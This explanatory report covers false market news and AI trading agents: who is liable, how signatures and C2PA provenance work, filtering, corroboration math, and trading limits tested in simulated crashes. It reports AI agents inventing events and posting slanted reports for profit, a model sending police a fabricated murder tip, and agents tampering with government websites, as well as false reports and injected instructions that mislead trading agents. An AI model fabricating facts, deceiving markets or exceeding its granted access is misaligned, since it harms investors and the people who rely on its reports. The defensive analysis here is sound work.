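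Honesty training also can't work on every part of a system like Byrd's. The trading program that chose the tone had never learned language and had no concept of truth for training to strengthen. The language model wrote an optimistic post because it was instructed to, and many honest analysts write such posts too. To prevent the manipulation, a designer would have to change the reward or take away the trader's control over the posts.

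### Incidents outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a deployed agent inventing an event and then trading on it. The nearest incident involved no trade. During an internal test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police invented information about an unsolved murder, as described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (2026). The agent was working on real websites, so the false report reached people who might have acted on it.

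Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that OpenAI's agents tampered with the websites of three US government agencies in the summer of 2026 and the company found out only much later. One was the SEC, and traders have good reason to believe what its site publishes. No known evidence connects the tampering with a trade.

The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A social media post doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote it, or which brokerage account its author trades from. The few studies that record messages between trading agents cover a single firm's system or a simulated market. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, none tracks coordination between firms in a live market, where regulators would need such records. An agent that earned a few hundred dollars from a slanted post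 about a small company would probably go unnoticed.

### Knowledge, intent and liability

An agent can't be a defendant because it isn't a legal person. Responsibility has to fall on its owner, its developer or another human or company, and liability for manipulation usually depends on what they knew or intended.

In the United States, many cases over false reports rely on Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule against securities fraud. The Supreme Court decided in 1976, in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder*, that a defendant must have intended to deceive, manipulate or defraud to violate the rule, so carelessness is not enough. Lower courts generally also accept recklessness, meaning an extreme disregard of an obvious danger of misleading people. Another law, on fraud in the sale of securities, lets the SEC bring some claims for negligence alone.

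Liability for false reports is broader in the European Union, where the Market Abuse Regulation covers people who ought to have known that a report was false as well as those who knew. French courts applied the regulation to Bloomberg over the Vinci hoax. A separate EU directive requires member states to make manipulation a crime, at least in serious cases where it is intentional.

These rules are easy to apply to a person who uses a language model to write about a fire that never happened, because the intent is the person's own, as it was when Mark Jakob wrote the Emulex release. Much the same is true of an owner who orders an agent to deceive other traders, even if the agent chose the company and the words, because the order is evidence of the owner's intent.

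If the Larkmoor agent's owner asked only for profit and did not know that the agent had invented the fire, a US court might find that no human intended to deceive. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), which discusses collusion between AI agents, notes that it may be impossible to ascribe intent in the traditional sense to such a system. The agent's records may not help, since Li and colleagues could rarely tell from the reasoning summaries they examined whether a false claim was a lie.

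The owner could still be liable. An owner who saw the agent's first false post, kept the profit and left the agent running would find it hard to deny recklessness. A firm might also find it hard if it gave an agent a brokerage account and the ability to post publicly after reading that similar models invent facts under commercial pressure. In the EU, a regulator could argue more directly that the owner ought to have known. That argument would be stronger against a trading firm with its own compliance staff than against a customer who had connected a popular assistant to a broker's app.

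Britain can also hold individuals responsible through its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named managers at financial firms accountable for conduct in their area. The Bank of England counts the regime among the existing protections against manipulation by AI, but acknowledges that it can be difficult in practice to establish who is ultimately liable for a model's decisions. A bank may rent its model from one company and its data from another, and each can say the false report began with someone else.

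## Proving where a report came from

The bank, the model company and the data company could settle part of their dispute if the false report had carried a digital signature proving who published it. A few broadcasters already sign their news programmes, but trading agents can't depend on signatures yet. Wang and Saxena suggest that an agent could act on a claim about a company only if that company has signed it, though they think nobody has the infrastructure for this.

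### How a digital signature works

Suppose Larkmoor signs its statement denying the factory fire. Its software first puts the text through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a fixed-size number that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single comma changes the fingerprint completely, and a good hash function makes it impractical to find another text with the same fingerprint.

Larkmoor has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Its software calculates the signature from the fingerprint and the private key. A reader's program then uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to the text. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the two calculations are:

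signing: s = h^d mod n

checking: h = s^e mod n

Here h is the fingerprint, s is the signature and d is the private key. The numbers e and n make up the public key, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n.

In a small example, n = 33, d = 7, e = 3 and the report's fingerprint is 5. Larkmoor's software calculates 5^7 = 78,125 and divides it by 33, and the remainder, 14, is the signature. The reader's program calculates 14^3 = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 and matches the fingerprint. If somebody alters the text on the way and its fingerprint becomes 6, the check fails because the remainder is still 5. Real keys use an n of more than 600 digits, because anyone who can find the two prime numbers that multiply to n (here 3 and 11) can work out the private key.

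A match proves only that someone used the private key that goes with this public key. A fraudster could create a new pair of keys and publish the public key under Larkmoor's name. To protect against this, an organisation called a certificate authority signs a certificate, which is a statement that a particular public key belongs to Larkmoor. The reader's program has a trust list of the authorities or publishers whose certificates it accepts.

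The program therefore has to check who signed a text, not just whether the signature is valid. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites research in which attackers replaced a file's signed record with a new one that had different contents.

To get a time stamp, Larkmoor sends the text's fingerprint to an independent service, which signs it together with the current time. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes an open standard for signing media, calls this "proof of existence". The time stamp shows that the text existed by that time, but not that it was new, since even a six-year-old article can get a time stamp today.

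A thief who copies the private key can produce signatures that pass all these calculations. When Larkmoor discovers the theft, it asks the certificate authority to revoke the certificate, which means declaring it no longer valid. This protects readers only if their programs check whether a certificate is still valid. The time stamp also helps, because it separates the statements Larkmoor signed before the theft from those the thief may have signed afterwards.

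### Origin and truth

These checks can show that the holder of Larkmoor's key signed this exact text and that the text existed by a certain time, but not that the factory is standing. A false denial signed by Larkmoor's managers would therefore pass every check.

C2PA (2025) acknowledges that its provenance credentials do not show whether the recorded information is true. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which develops technical standards for news organisations, certifies publishers' identities but says in *Media Provenance* that it does not judge whether what they publish is true. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that a reader's trust in the content should depend on how far they trust the signer.

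Proof of origin is still valuable, because many false reports work by borrowing somebody else's reputation. In one of Wang and Saxena's experiments, false reports that had changed the agent's decision every time had no effect once the researchers removed either the named source or the urgent wording, even though the claims stayed the same. The agent had given weight to a name it could not check. Lu and Zhang's filter, which accepted only familiar publishers, failed for the same reason. If publishers signed their reports, such a filter could verify the signatures.

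### Logins, wires and filings

Most protections now in use check the person who publishes a text but attach no proof to the text itself. For example, Twitter introduced login codes a month after the AP hack. A code sent by text message goes to whoever controls the phone number, so it no longer protects an account once someone else takes over that number, as Eric Council did with the one linked to the SEC's account.

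A verification mark on a social media account is even weaker evidence. At best, it shows that the platform once confirmed who owned the account, which doesn't prove who wrote a particular post. Twitter, now X, began selling its blue mark to subscribers in 2022, so a blue mark there may not even show that the platform confirmed the owner's identity.

A press-release wire has to confirm that the sender of a release really represents the company. Mark Jakob, a former Internet Wire employee, got a false release past its staff. A machine that receives a release under the wire's name can't repeat the check, so it depends on the wire's staff having been careful. Bloomberg had to check the sender itself when it received the false Vinci email. If Vinci had routinely signed its releases digitally, Bloomberg's software could have found that the email had no valid signature in much less than the 64 seconds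 Bloomberg took to publish a headline.

The SEC has tightened access to EDGAR, where false bids for Avon and Fitbit appeared. Filers previously used access codes that several people could share. The SEC's *Keep Filing—Enroll in EDGAR Next Now* (2025) announced that from 15 September 2025, companies must name the individuals who may file for them. Each individual needs a personal account with Login.gov, the US government's login service, and must prove their identity in more than one way when logging in.

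XBRL International, which maintains a computer-readable format for financial reports, confirmed in *EDGAR Next is now mandatory for all filers* (2025) that the old logins no longer work and that everyone who files for a company must have a defined role. According to the law firm Dorsey's *EDGAR Next*, companies must also appoint two account administrators, and those that had not enrolled by 19 December 2025 must apply again with a notarised form.

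These rules make it harder to file under a stolen identity and easier to trace a filing to a person. They would probably deter someone like Robert Murray, who tried to hide behind a false name, but they don't establish that a bidder has any money. Jonathan Larmore made the false WeWork bid through a firm he had created himself, and he would have passed a login check.

A login also can't protect a document after publication. If an intruder changed a company's filing on the SEC's website, a reader could detect the change by checking a signature on the filing itself, but not by confirming that its author had logged in properly.

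### Content credentials

The C2PA standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a text, picture or video. The manifest lists where the file came from, how people edited it and whether they used AI. C2PA (2026) counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard, but that figure doesn't show how much of the news they sign.

Cameras were among the first products to sign files. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera to do so, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Canon (2026) announced a service for news organisations in May 2026 that issues certificates and adds trusted time stamps to pictures from two of its cameras.

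Text came later, although it is what trading programs mostly read. In January 2026 Young and colleagues wrote that the standard worked only for limited kinds of text, such as Office documents and PDF files. Version 2.3, which C2PA announced the next month, added plain text. Version 2.4 followed in April. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes three ways to attach a manifest:

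- as invisible characters at the end of the text
- as a marked block in a comment or at the top of a file
- in the code of a web page, either whole or as a link.

Encypher, a company that helped write this part of the standard, says the invisible characters survive copying and pasting. But software that deletes invisible characters to protect an agent from hidden text will remove these too. If a feed shortens a headline or changes its punctuation, the text will no longer match the fingerprint, even if the manifest arrives.

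A valid C2PA signature may not identify the publisher. Since version 2.0, the main signature has identified only the tool that produced the file, such as a camera or an editing program. Publishers can add their identity with a second signature, defined in a separate specification by the Creator Assertions Working Group. At a meeting in Toronto in April 2026, the chair of IPTC's provenance committee argued that "C2PA alone is insufficient" and that media companies need both. A trading program that accepted any valid C2PA signature could confirm that approved software had signed a report of Larkmoor's fire, but not whether Reuters or a short seller had used that software.

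Before 2026, a company could join the interim trust list by doing little more than emailing its certificate, according to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*. Now only products that pass C2PA's conformance programme can produce signatures that count as trusted.

IPTC runs its own trust list for publishers, which names eight organisations: the broadcasters BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, WDR, Deutsche Welle, France Télévisions and RTÉ, and the news agencies AFP and NTB. More have applied. France Télévisions was the first news provider to sign its daily output routinely, according to IPTC's *FranceTV sign news broadcasts using C2PA*. IPTC reported that at a meeting in Tokyo in October 2026, Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism and a Japanese broadcaster revealed that it had used C2PA for a year. This is progress, but France Télévisions signs its 1 p.m. and 8 p.m. television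 news, not the headlines that reach trading programs in milliseconds.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon added C2PA signatures to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and had to suspend the service within weeks. The photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw that let the camera sign pictures it had not taken. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon stopped issuing certificates and told customers in September it would invalidate the ones it had issued, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

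Cameras that already had certificates could go on signing after the service was suspended, as long as their owners kept them disconnected from Nikon's online service. Nikon warns in its manual that a camera that stays offline after a revocation will still display its certificate as valid.

The larger problem was in the tools people use to verify pictures. They could check whether Nikon had revoked a certificate, but didn't by default, and Nikon couldn't make other people's software run the check. When Horshack forced the check, his picture of the pug correctly failed verification.

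*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates Nikon's revocation of the certificate to November 2025. More than six months later, the researchers checked a picture that Horshack's camera had signed. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, and another approved tool reported it as invalid. Neither tool reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

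Golaszewski and colleagues, who work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency, found several weaknesses in the standard itself:

- Tools don't have to check for revoked certificates.
- Someone can replace a time stamp without the tools detecting it.
- Some parts of a file, such as the location of a photograph, can lie outside the signature's protection.
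- The conformance programme relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine their code.

Some signatures also pass a check and later fail it. C2PA's *Content Credentials* states that tools can keep checking a signature indefinitely if it has a trusted time stamp. But a picture from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

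Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that people should not yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. Kaptur's account of the Toronto meeting is more optimistic and attributes most of the remaining difficulty to newsrooms' equipment. The Golaszewski team's security analysis deserves more weight on this point because it demonstrates forgeries that the approved tools accept. They criticize how the standard uses cryptography, not the underlying mathematics, so C2PA could correct most of the faults. Version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of the team's suggestions, but they found that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

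### Reports that company officers sign

An ordinary digital signature on a company's PDF report does little to show whether the signer had the authority to speak for the company, according to XBRL International's *GLEIF makes the case for verifiable identity in digital documents* (2026). For example, the file may show that somebody called Jane Marsh signed Larkmoor's results, but not that she is its finance director or which of several companies called Larkmoor she works for.

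The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of 20-character codes, each of which identifies one company or other organisation. A newer, verifiable version of the code, the vLEI, is a digital credential that links it to the people who may act for the organisation and to their roles. With this credential, Marsh could sign the results as Larkmoor's finance director, and a program could check her name, role and company together.

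When GLEIF signs its own annual reports, its chair, chief executive and auditors can each sign particular sections, or even single facts. This suits machine readers, which often extract one figure from a long report and discard the rest. A program could check that the auditors had signed a revenue figure before trading on it.

Few companies appear to be near this stage. GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* counts nearly 3 million active codes, but a code is only an entry in a register and can't sign anything. In the same report, GLEIF welcomes six organisations that can issue vLEIs, which gives a better idea of the newer system's size. GLEIF's *Expanding vLEI Ecosystem* (2025) describes the standard for signing financial reports with vLEIs as a draft awaiting approval. GLEIF's own reports show that the method works, but they don't show that companies want it.

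### Six false reports and three checks

The table applies these checks to past false reports, assuming that the real publisher signs everything it publishes and stores its private key separately from its social media accounts, and that readers' programs look for the signature.

| Situation | Account or login check | Publisher's signature | Time stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked genuine account: the AP tweet, 2013 | passes | fails | no help |
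| Impostor account: James Craig's fake research firms, 2013 | fails if the program knows the real account | fails | no help |
| False filing: the bid for Avon, 2015 | passes | fails if the bidder doesn't exist, passes if a real company signs its own false bid | no help |
| Publisher's own error: Dow Jones on Google and Apple, 2017 | passes | passes | no help |
| Old story shown as new: United Airlines, 2008 | passes | passes | reveals the story's age if the original stamp survives |
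| Honest outlet repeating a rumour: Reuters on tariffs, 2025 | passes | passes | no help |

The hacked AP tweet is the best argument for signatures. It came from AP's real account, so checking the account would not have exposed it, but the hackers could not have signed it without AP's private key. Tweets were then limited to 140 characters, too few for a signature, but AP could have linked each one to a signed copy on its own website. A program could then have detected the missing copy within a second, while AP's formal denial took about four minutes.

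Storing the signing key separately from the newsroom's social media tool is essential. If the tool automatically signs whatever staff post, an intruder who takes it over can sign false reports too. Using a separate system to sign each post takes extra time and effort, which is a burden when news is breaking.

A signature would not have protected every program in 2013. Hunsader believed many sold because the price was falling, and a price has no publisher whose signature they could check.

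The time stamp would have helped with the United Airlines story only if the *Chicago Tribune*'s 2002 stamp had stayed with the article. A website that signed its pages each time it displayed them would have given the old story a new date. A fraudster could also use the weakness that Golaszewski and colleagues found in C2PA's time stamps to replace an old date with a recent one.

No check in the table catches the Dow Jones error or the tariff rumour, because the publishers really published those reports. A signature might have made matters worse by causing a program to give more weight to a false headline.

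### News without a signature

Many true first reports are unsigned. A neighbour who posts a video of a real fire at Larkmoor's factory won't have a certificate to sign it with. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that an agent waiting for a signed claim would ignore true early reports as well as false ones.

For some kinds of news, the signed source is published before the articles about it. *Track or Follow?* (2026) studied web news that AI trading agents read and found that 72% of the articles about a company's earnings filing appeared after the filing itself, so an agent could have read the filing instead. The study also compared language models' judgements of web news with price movements from the first trade after publication, and found a correlation of only 0.023, where 1 would be a perfect match. An agent that trades on such articles therefore loses little by checking them before it trades.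 The analysis was exploratory and covered only web articles, so these findings may not hold for the fast commercial feeds that professional traders buy. They also don't help with events such as a factory fire, where there is no earlier filing to read.

The absence of a signature is also weak evidence that a report is false. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a C2PA record as evidence when it is present and "silent when absent". Suppose a publisher signs a share a of its genuine reports, and a share b of those signatures reaches the reader intact. If a program rejects every unsigned report in that publisher's name, its false-positive rate is:

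1 − a × b

If the publisher signs 95% of its reports but only half the signatures arrive intact, the program will reject 52.5% of genuine reports. If 99% arrive intact, it will reject about 6%. The check that would have caught the AP tweet is therefore practical only for publishers who sign almost everything and whose signatures almost always arrive intact.

Many signed records are currently lost before a file reaches its audience. Kaptur reports that older newsroom tools strip the records when they import a file, that a file converted to another format no longer matches its fingerprint, and that the networks that deliver files to readers often drop the records. Most news organisations can't yet preserve an unbroken record from the camera to the audience.

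Machine processing also removes proof of where a report came from. A language model that summarises a signed article produces a new text with a different fingerprint, and news analytics software replaces the article with a few numbers, so the original signature can't verify the summary or the numbers.

An intermediary could check an article's signature when it arrives and include the result in its summary or score. It could also sign its own output and link to the original. The trader would still have to trust the intermediary to check properly and summarise accurately, but would know which company to blame for a mistake. None of the academic trading agents that *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed both checks a report's source and compares the report against other sources, so the trading programs would need changes too.

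IPTC's members have discussed whether a quotation could carry cryptographic proof that leads back to its source. Such proof could have exposed the tariff rumour of April 2025. A program following the link from the headline to a signed transcript would have found that Kevin Hassett had only said the president would decide.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a hidden watermark in a picture can survive copying and help a program find a lost record. Watermarking works less well for news headlines. Young and colleagues note that rewording defeats text watermarks and that detection gets worse as texts get shorter.

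### Small publishers and anonymous sources

Trust lists can favour large organisations, which have the staff to obtain certificates and manage keys. All eight publishers on IPTC's list are established broadcasters or news agencies. The first accurate report of a fire at Larkmoor might come from a local newspaper with three employees, and a program that ignored unlisted publishers would miss it.

IPTC replies that any publisher, member or not, can get a certificate, and that a certificate confirms only who the publisher is, not the quality of its journalism. It is also planning a simple signing tool for publishers that can't build their own. These measures would make joining easier, but a program's owner may still accept only a few famous publishers.

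Small outlets could gain more from signing than large ones. At the Toronto meeting, Marianne Fjellhaug of Media Cluster Norway presented a study of over 6,000 people in Britain, the United States and Norway. People generally trusted a publisher more when they saw more information about a report's provenance, and the least trusted publishers gained the most. This gives publishers an incentive to sign, but some of the extra trust may be misplaced, because a record of origin doesn't make a report any more likely to be true.

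Signed records can also endanger people. A photograph's record may include the time, the place and the camera, which could identify a witness. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* treats these records as a new source of data that others can store and use. At the Toronto meeting, the forum's Kate Kaye called for protecting the privacy of journalists and their sources.

A news organisation can protect a source by signing the article in its own name. Readers then know which organisation vouches for the claim, and the organisation knows who made it. Removing details from a photograph is harder, because any change normally breaks the signature. C2PA lets cameras leave some details unprotected by the signature so that people can delete them later. Golaszewski and colleagues showed that this also let them insert a false location into a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and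 one approved tool did not detect the change. They recommend that the signature cover the whole file and that further signatures record any removals.

Privacy was also C2PA's reason for making revocation checks optional. Under its rules, a program checks a certificate by asking an online service about it, which can reveal what the user is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend downloading a complete list of revoked certificates instead, so that nobody learns which one the user is checking. C2PA forbids this method, though it would protect privacy and help detect stolen keys.

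None of this helps a Larkmoor employee who sees a real fire, fears dismissal and posts about it from an anonymous account. Without a newspaper to sign the report, a program that checks only signatures can't distinguish the employee from the short seller who invented the fire.

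## Checking a report before acting on it, and limiting the loss

An agent needs evidence from outside a post about the Larkmoor fire to tell whether a frightened employee wrote it or a short seller made it up. The agent's owner can limit how much it trades until it has that evidence.

### Why a text filter must fail

A filter that checks only a post's text gives identical posts the same result. If the employee and the short seller write the same post, the filter either blocks a true report or lets a false one through. In practice the posts usually differ a little, but Wang and Saxena point out that the named sources and urgent wording that made their false reports effective are also normal in real breaking news.

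A filter can rely on differences between false and true reports that have nothing to do with their accuracy. Lu and Zhang's statistical filter worked at first because a language model could predict the words of the false articles more easily than those of ordinary news. Predictable wording is a sign of machine writing, not of falsehood, so the filter could pass a lie written by a person and block a true report that a journalist drafted with AI.

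A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a filter is good, because a filter that blocks everything has a rate of zero. Suppose an agent receives 950 genuine reports and 50 false ones in a year, and acts on every false report that gets through. The owner can choose between two filters:

| Filter | False reports blocked | Attack success rate | Genuine reports blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
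| Strict | 45 of 50 | 10% | 380 of 950 | 40% |
| Lenient | 35 of 50 | 30% | 38 of 950 | 4% |

The strict filter looks three times as good if we compare only attack success rates, but it blocks 342 more genuine reports to catch ten more false ones. The comparison is fair if both filters are first set to the same false-positive rate, say 5%. Wang and Saxena recommend publishing the whole curve of attack success rate against false-positive rate.

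The genuine reports in such a test have to include dramatic ones. Wang and Saxena report that attacks succeeded 9% of the time against their best multi-agent arrangement, compared with 74% for a debate. They also report a false-positive rate of about zero for that arrangement, but they measured it only on ordinary news.

### Three copies of one report

Corroboration changes the odds that a report is true. Odds divide the probability that it is true by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25. New evidence updates them as follows:

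posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the report were true than if it were false. Suppose the anonymous post about Larkmoor has a 20% chance of being true, and a local news site then carries the story. If the site would run such a story 80% of the time for a real fire and 20% of the time for a false rumour, the likelihood ratio is 4.

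Two other sites automatically copy the local story. They would copy it whether or not the factory had burned, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A reporter who phones the fire service adds new evidence, here with another likelihood ratio of 4.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability of a real fire |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous post | 0.25 | 20% |
| Post and local site | 1 | 50% |
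| Post, local site and two copies | 1 | 50% |
| The same, with all three stories wrongly counted as independent | 16 | 94% |
| Post, local site, two copies and the reporter's call | 4 | 80% |

Three copies of one source therefore count once. The difficulty is recognising copies, because a rewritten story may not name its source.

Asking several models for their opinion has a similar weakness. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls to buy or sell from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. The correlation between the models' errors, ρ, was 0.96, where 1 would mean that they were always right or wrong together. Zhang converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

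n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ) = 3 / 2.92 = 1.03

The majority vote of the three was right 59.9% of the time, whereas a majority of independent voters would be expected to be right 64.9% of the time. More than 95% of their joint calls were unanimous recommendations to buy, even after the market had fallen. The calls didn't test how the three respond to false reports, and a broader list of stocks might produce more disagreement. But *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a similar pattern with ten agents that bet on the answers to factual questions. They were all right or all wrong far more often than independent forecasters would have been.

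Some models already respond to a report by requesting confirmation. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* replayed old hoaxes to three models that each held 300 shares. When shown the false AP tweet of 2013 or the false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna kept its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, and in 307 of them it replied that the news needed confirming. But it sold all its shares every time it was shown the false Emulex press release, so it apparently didn't treat a formal announcement in the company's name with the same caution.

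Gemini 3.5 Flash did well on the AP tweet because it recognised the 2013 hoax, which won't necessarily help it recognise a new one. When the tweet named Barack Obama, the model sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", the model sold in 96%.

### Acting now or waiting

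Waiting for a second source costs money when the report is true, because the price moves in the meantime. Let p be the probability that the report is true. Acting at once gains g if it is true and loses l if it is false. Waiting gains a smaller amount, h, if it is true and nothing if it is false. The average results are:

acting at once: p × g − (1 − p) × l

waiting: p × h

Acting at once is better only if

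p > l / (l + g − h)

With g = 1.0%, h = 0.4% and l = 0.9% of the value of the position, the threshold is 0.9 / 1.5, or 60%. At $60 a share, the Larkmoor agent's 1,000 shares are worth $60,000. Given only the local site's story and its copies, p is 50%, and selling at once would gain $30 on average, compared with $120 for waiting. After the reporter's call, p is 80%, and selling at once would gain $372 on average, compared with $192 for waiting. An agent that had counted the copies as independent reports would have sold too early.

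The 50% case also shows why an agent should compare selling with waiting rather than with doing nothing. An immediate sale has a positive average gain whenever p is above 47%, so an agent that checked only for an expected profit would sell at 50%, even though waiting is better.

The threshold depends on how quickly the news loses its value. It falls to 47% if waiting would lose the whole gain, making h zero, and rises to 90% if waiting would still earn 0.9%. Slow agents therefore have less reason to skip a check. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* measured TradingAgents, a widely used academic design, at over four minutes per decision, so another 30 seconds for a check would add little.

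Always waiting would cost the Larkmoor owner $360 on each true report and save $540 on each false one. To weigh these amounts with the formula, an agent would have to estimate p from how often similar reports had turned out to be true, and a new kind of hoax has no such record. The formula also assumes that waiting will reveal whether the report is true. If a second outlet repeats a false report and the agent mistakes that for confirmation, it still loses money. The trading firms that waited in 2013 had an unusually easy check because reporters were already at the White House.

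### Smaller orders and hard limits

An owner can also let the agent sell some of the shares at once and the rest after confirmation. Wang and Saxena propose requiring stronger evidence for larger trades, so a single unconfirmed item can change only a set fraction of the account. Suppose the Larkmoor agent may sell 10% of its shares immediately. A false report costs $54 instead of $540. A true one earns $276, compared with $600 for selling everything at once and $240 for waiting for confirmation.

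If the agent's estimate of p is right, a partial sale never does better on average than the better of selling everything or selling nothing, but it offers protection if the estimate is wrong. Wang and Saxena also propose that an agent trade less when it has less confidence in the source. They expect developers to adopt these two measures first because both are relatively easy to add, but they tested neither.

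These limits, like an agent's permissions, belong in ordinary software outside the model. A model that accepts a false report of a factory fire may also treat the fire as a reason to make a larger trade. Na and colleagues warn against giving one agent both the safety checks and the final decision, since an attacker who corrupts that agent bypasses every earlier check. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined the published code of seven trading systems and found none that enforced a loss limit or a position limit outside the model. The code released for one of them, QuantAgent, lacked the risk agent and the loss limit that its paper described.

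Conventional trading programs already face stricter rules. According to the same study, an SEC rule requires brokers to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. But a credit check would probably not stop the Larkmoor agent from selling 1,000 shares that its owner already holds.

The study also tested limits in a simulated market for one stock worth $100 a share. Given an unsourced report that the company was under investigation, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose to sell every time and GPT-5.6 Luna 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. Simulated agents then followed these answers, each holding 300 shares and deciding every four minutes. The false report made the price fall at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run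 with 300.

The researchers then added three controls. The first made agents ignore any headline that lacked a second source. The second froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The third capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents after the false report and after two shocks that involved no report.

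| Controls | False report | One large seller | Crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Market without agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The second source got a perfect score partly because nothing in the simulation confirmed the false report. When half of the 400 agents acted on it anyway, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Adding the freeze and the limits prevented all of those crashes. Corroboration also didn't help with the other two shocks, in which agents sold because the price was falling.

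A loss limit has to stop the agent from trading rather than make it sell. When the researchers used stop orders that sold the shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of sales triggered the next, as happened on a small scale to the Larkmoor shareholder whose stop order sold at $51.

The freeze sometimes interrupted normal trading. In an hour without a shock, it stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the Gemini agents' own purchases moved the price. After true news that cut the share's value by 8%, the controls helped the owners as a group. Without controls, the agents pushed the price down too far and left their owners 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. A single agent that sold before the others could have done better than one that was frozen, so each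 owner has a reason to want limits on other owners' agents.

These results depend on a simplified market in a thinly traded share. When agents made decisions at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, 400 of them crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 crashed it in 97%. Crashing a market five times as deep took about 1,500 agents. Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agent accounts by September 2026, so 1,500 is roughly 1% of them, but those agents would all have to trade the same share on the same model's decisions.

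The study recommends that a person always be able to revoke an agent's authority to trade, and that large or urgent orders need a second approval. It tested neither measure, and Wang and Saxena did not test human approval. It is therefore unknown how often customers would reject a proposed sale, particularly when the false report is as convincing to them as to the agent.

### How alike agents trade

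The simulated crashes required many agents to sell at about the same time. In some experiments, real models trade alike even when they can't communicate. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents $100,000 each in simulated money and let them trade at live market prices for seven days in October 2026. Each of four models ran 50 agents, in five groups of ten. One group per model worked in isolation, and the others could read their peers' posts or notes.

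All 50 agents that ran on Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Five of the isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second. Communication made the agents' investments more similar for two of the models. Excluding a fund that tracks the S&P 500, pairs of isolated DeepSeek agents had an average of 14% of their money in the same shares, compared with 30% to 40% in the communicating groups. The agents all had the same instructions and research tools, which probably made them more alike than the agents of unrelated customers would be. Simulated orders also can't move real prices, so the experiment doesn't show how similar trades would affect the market.

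Better models may make the problem worse. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that a gap between the price and the share's true value explained. What remained was more similar among more capable models, and pairs from the same company were not significantly more alike than other pairs. Buying agents from several companies may therefore add little variety. If each of N agents has an error with variance σ² and the errors have an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is:

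(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not. In this experiment the second term was 0.010 and a single model's variance was 0.021, so even an unlimited number of agents would have removed only about half of that variance.

Similar behaviour can also be useful. In a simulated market run by Ross and colleagues, replacing random traders with accurately informed agents brought the price closer to the true value. When all the agents read the same misleading commentary, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The commentary also told the agents to trade on a lower estimate of value, so they received an injected instruction as well as false evidence.

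*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) likewise found that prices in markets of AI agents stayed near their true value, and that the agents' results varied less than people's. In a simulation in Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), two agents posted misleading messages and pushed the price of a share worth $28 up to $30.80. Lopez-Lira had set up four of the other seven traders as easily influenced followers, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would follow such messages.

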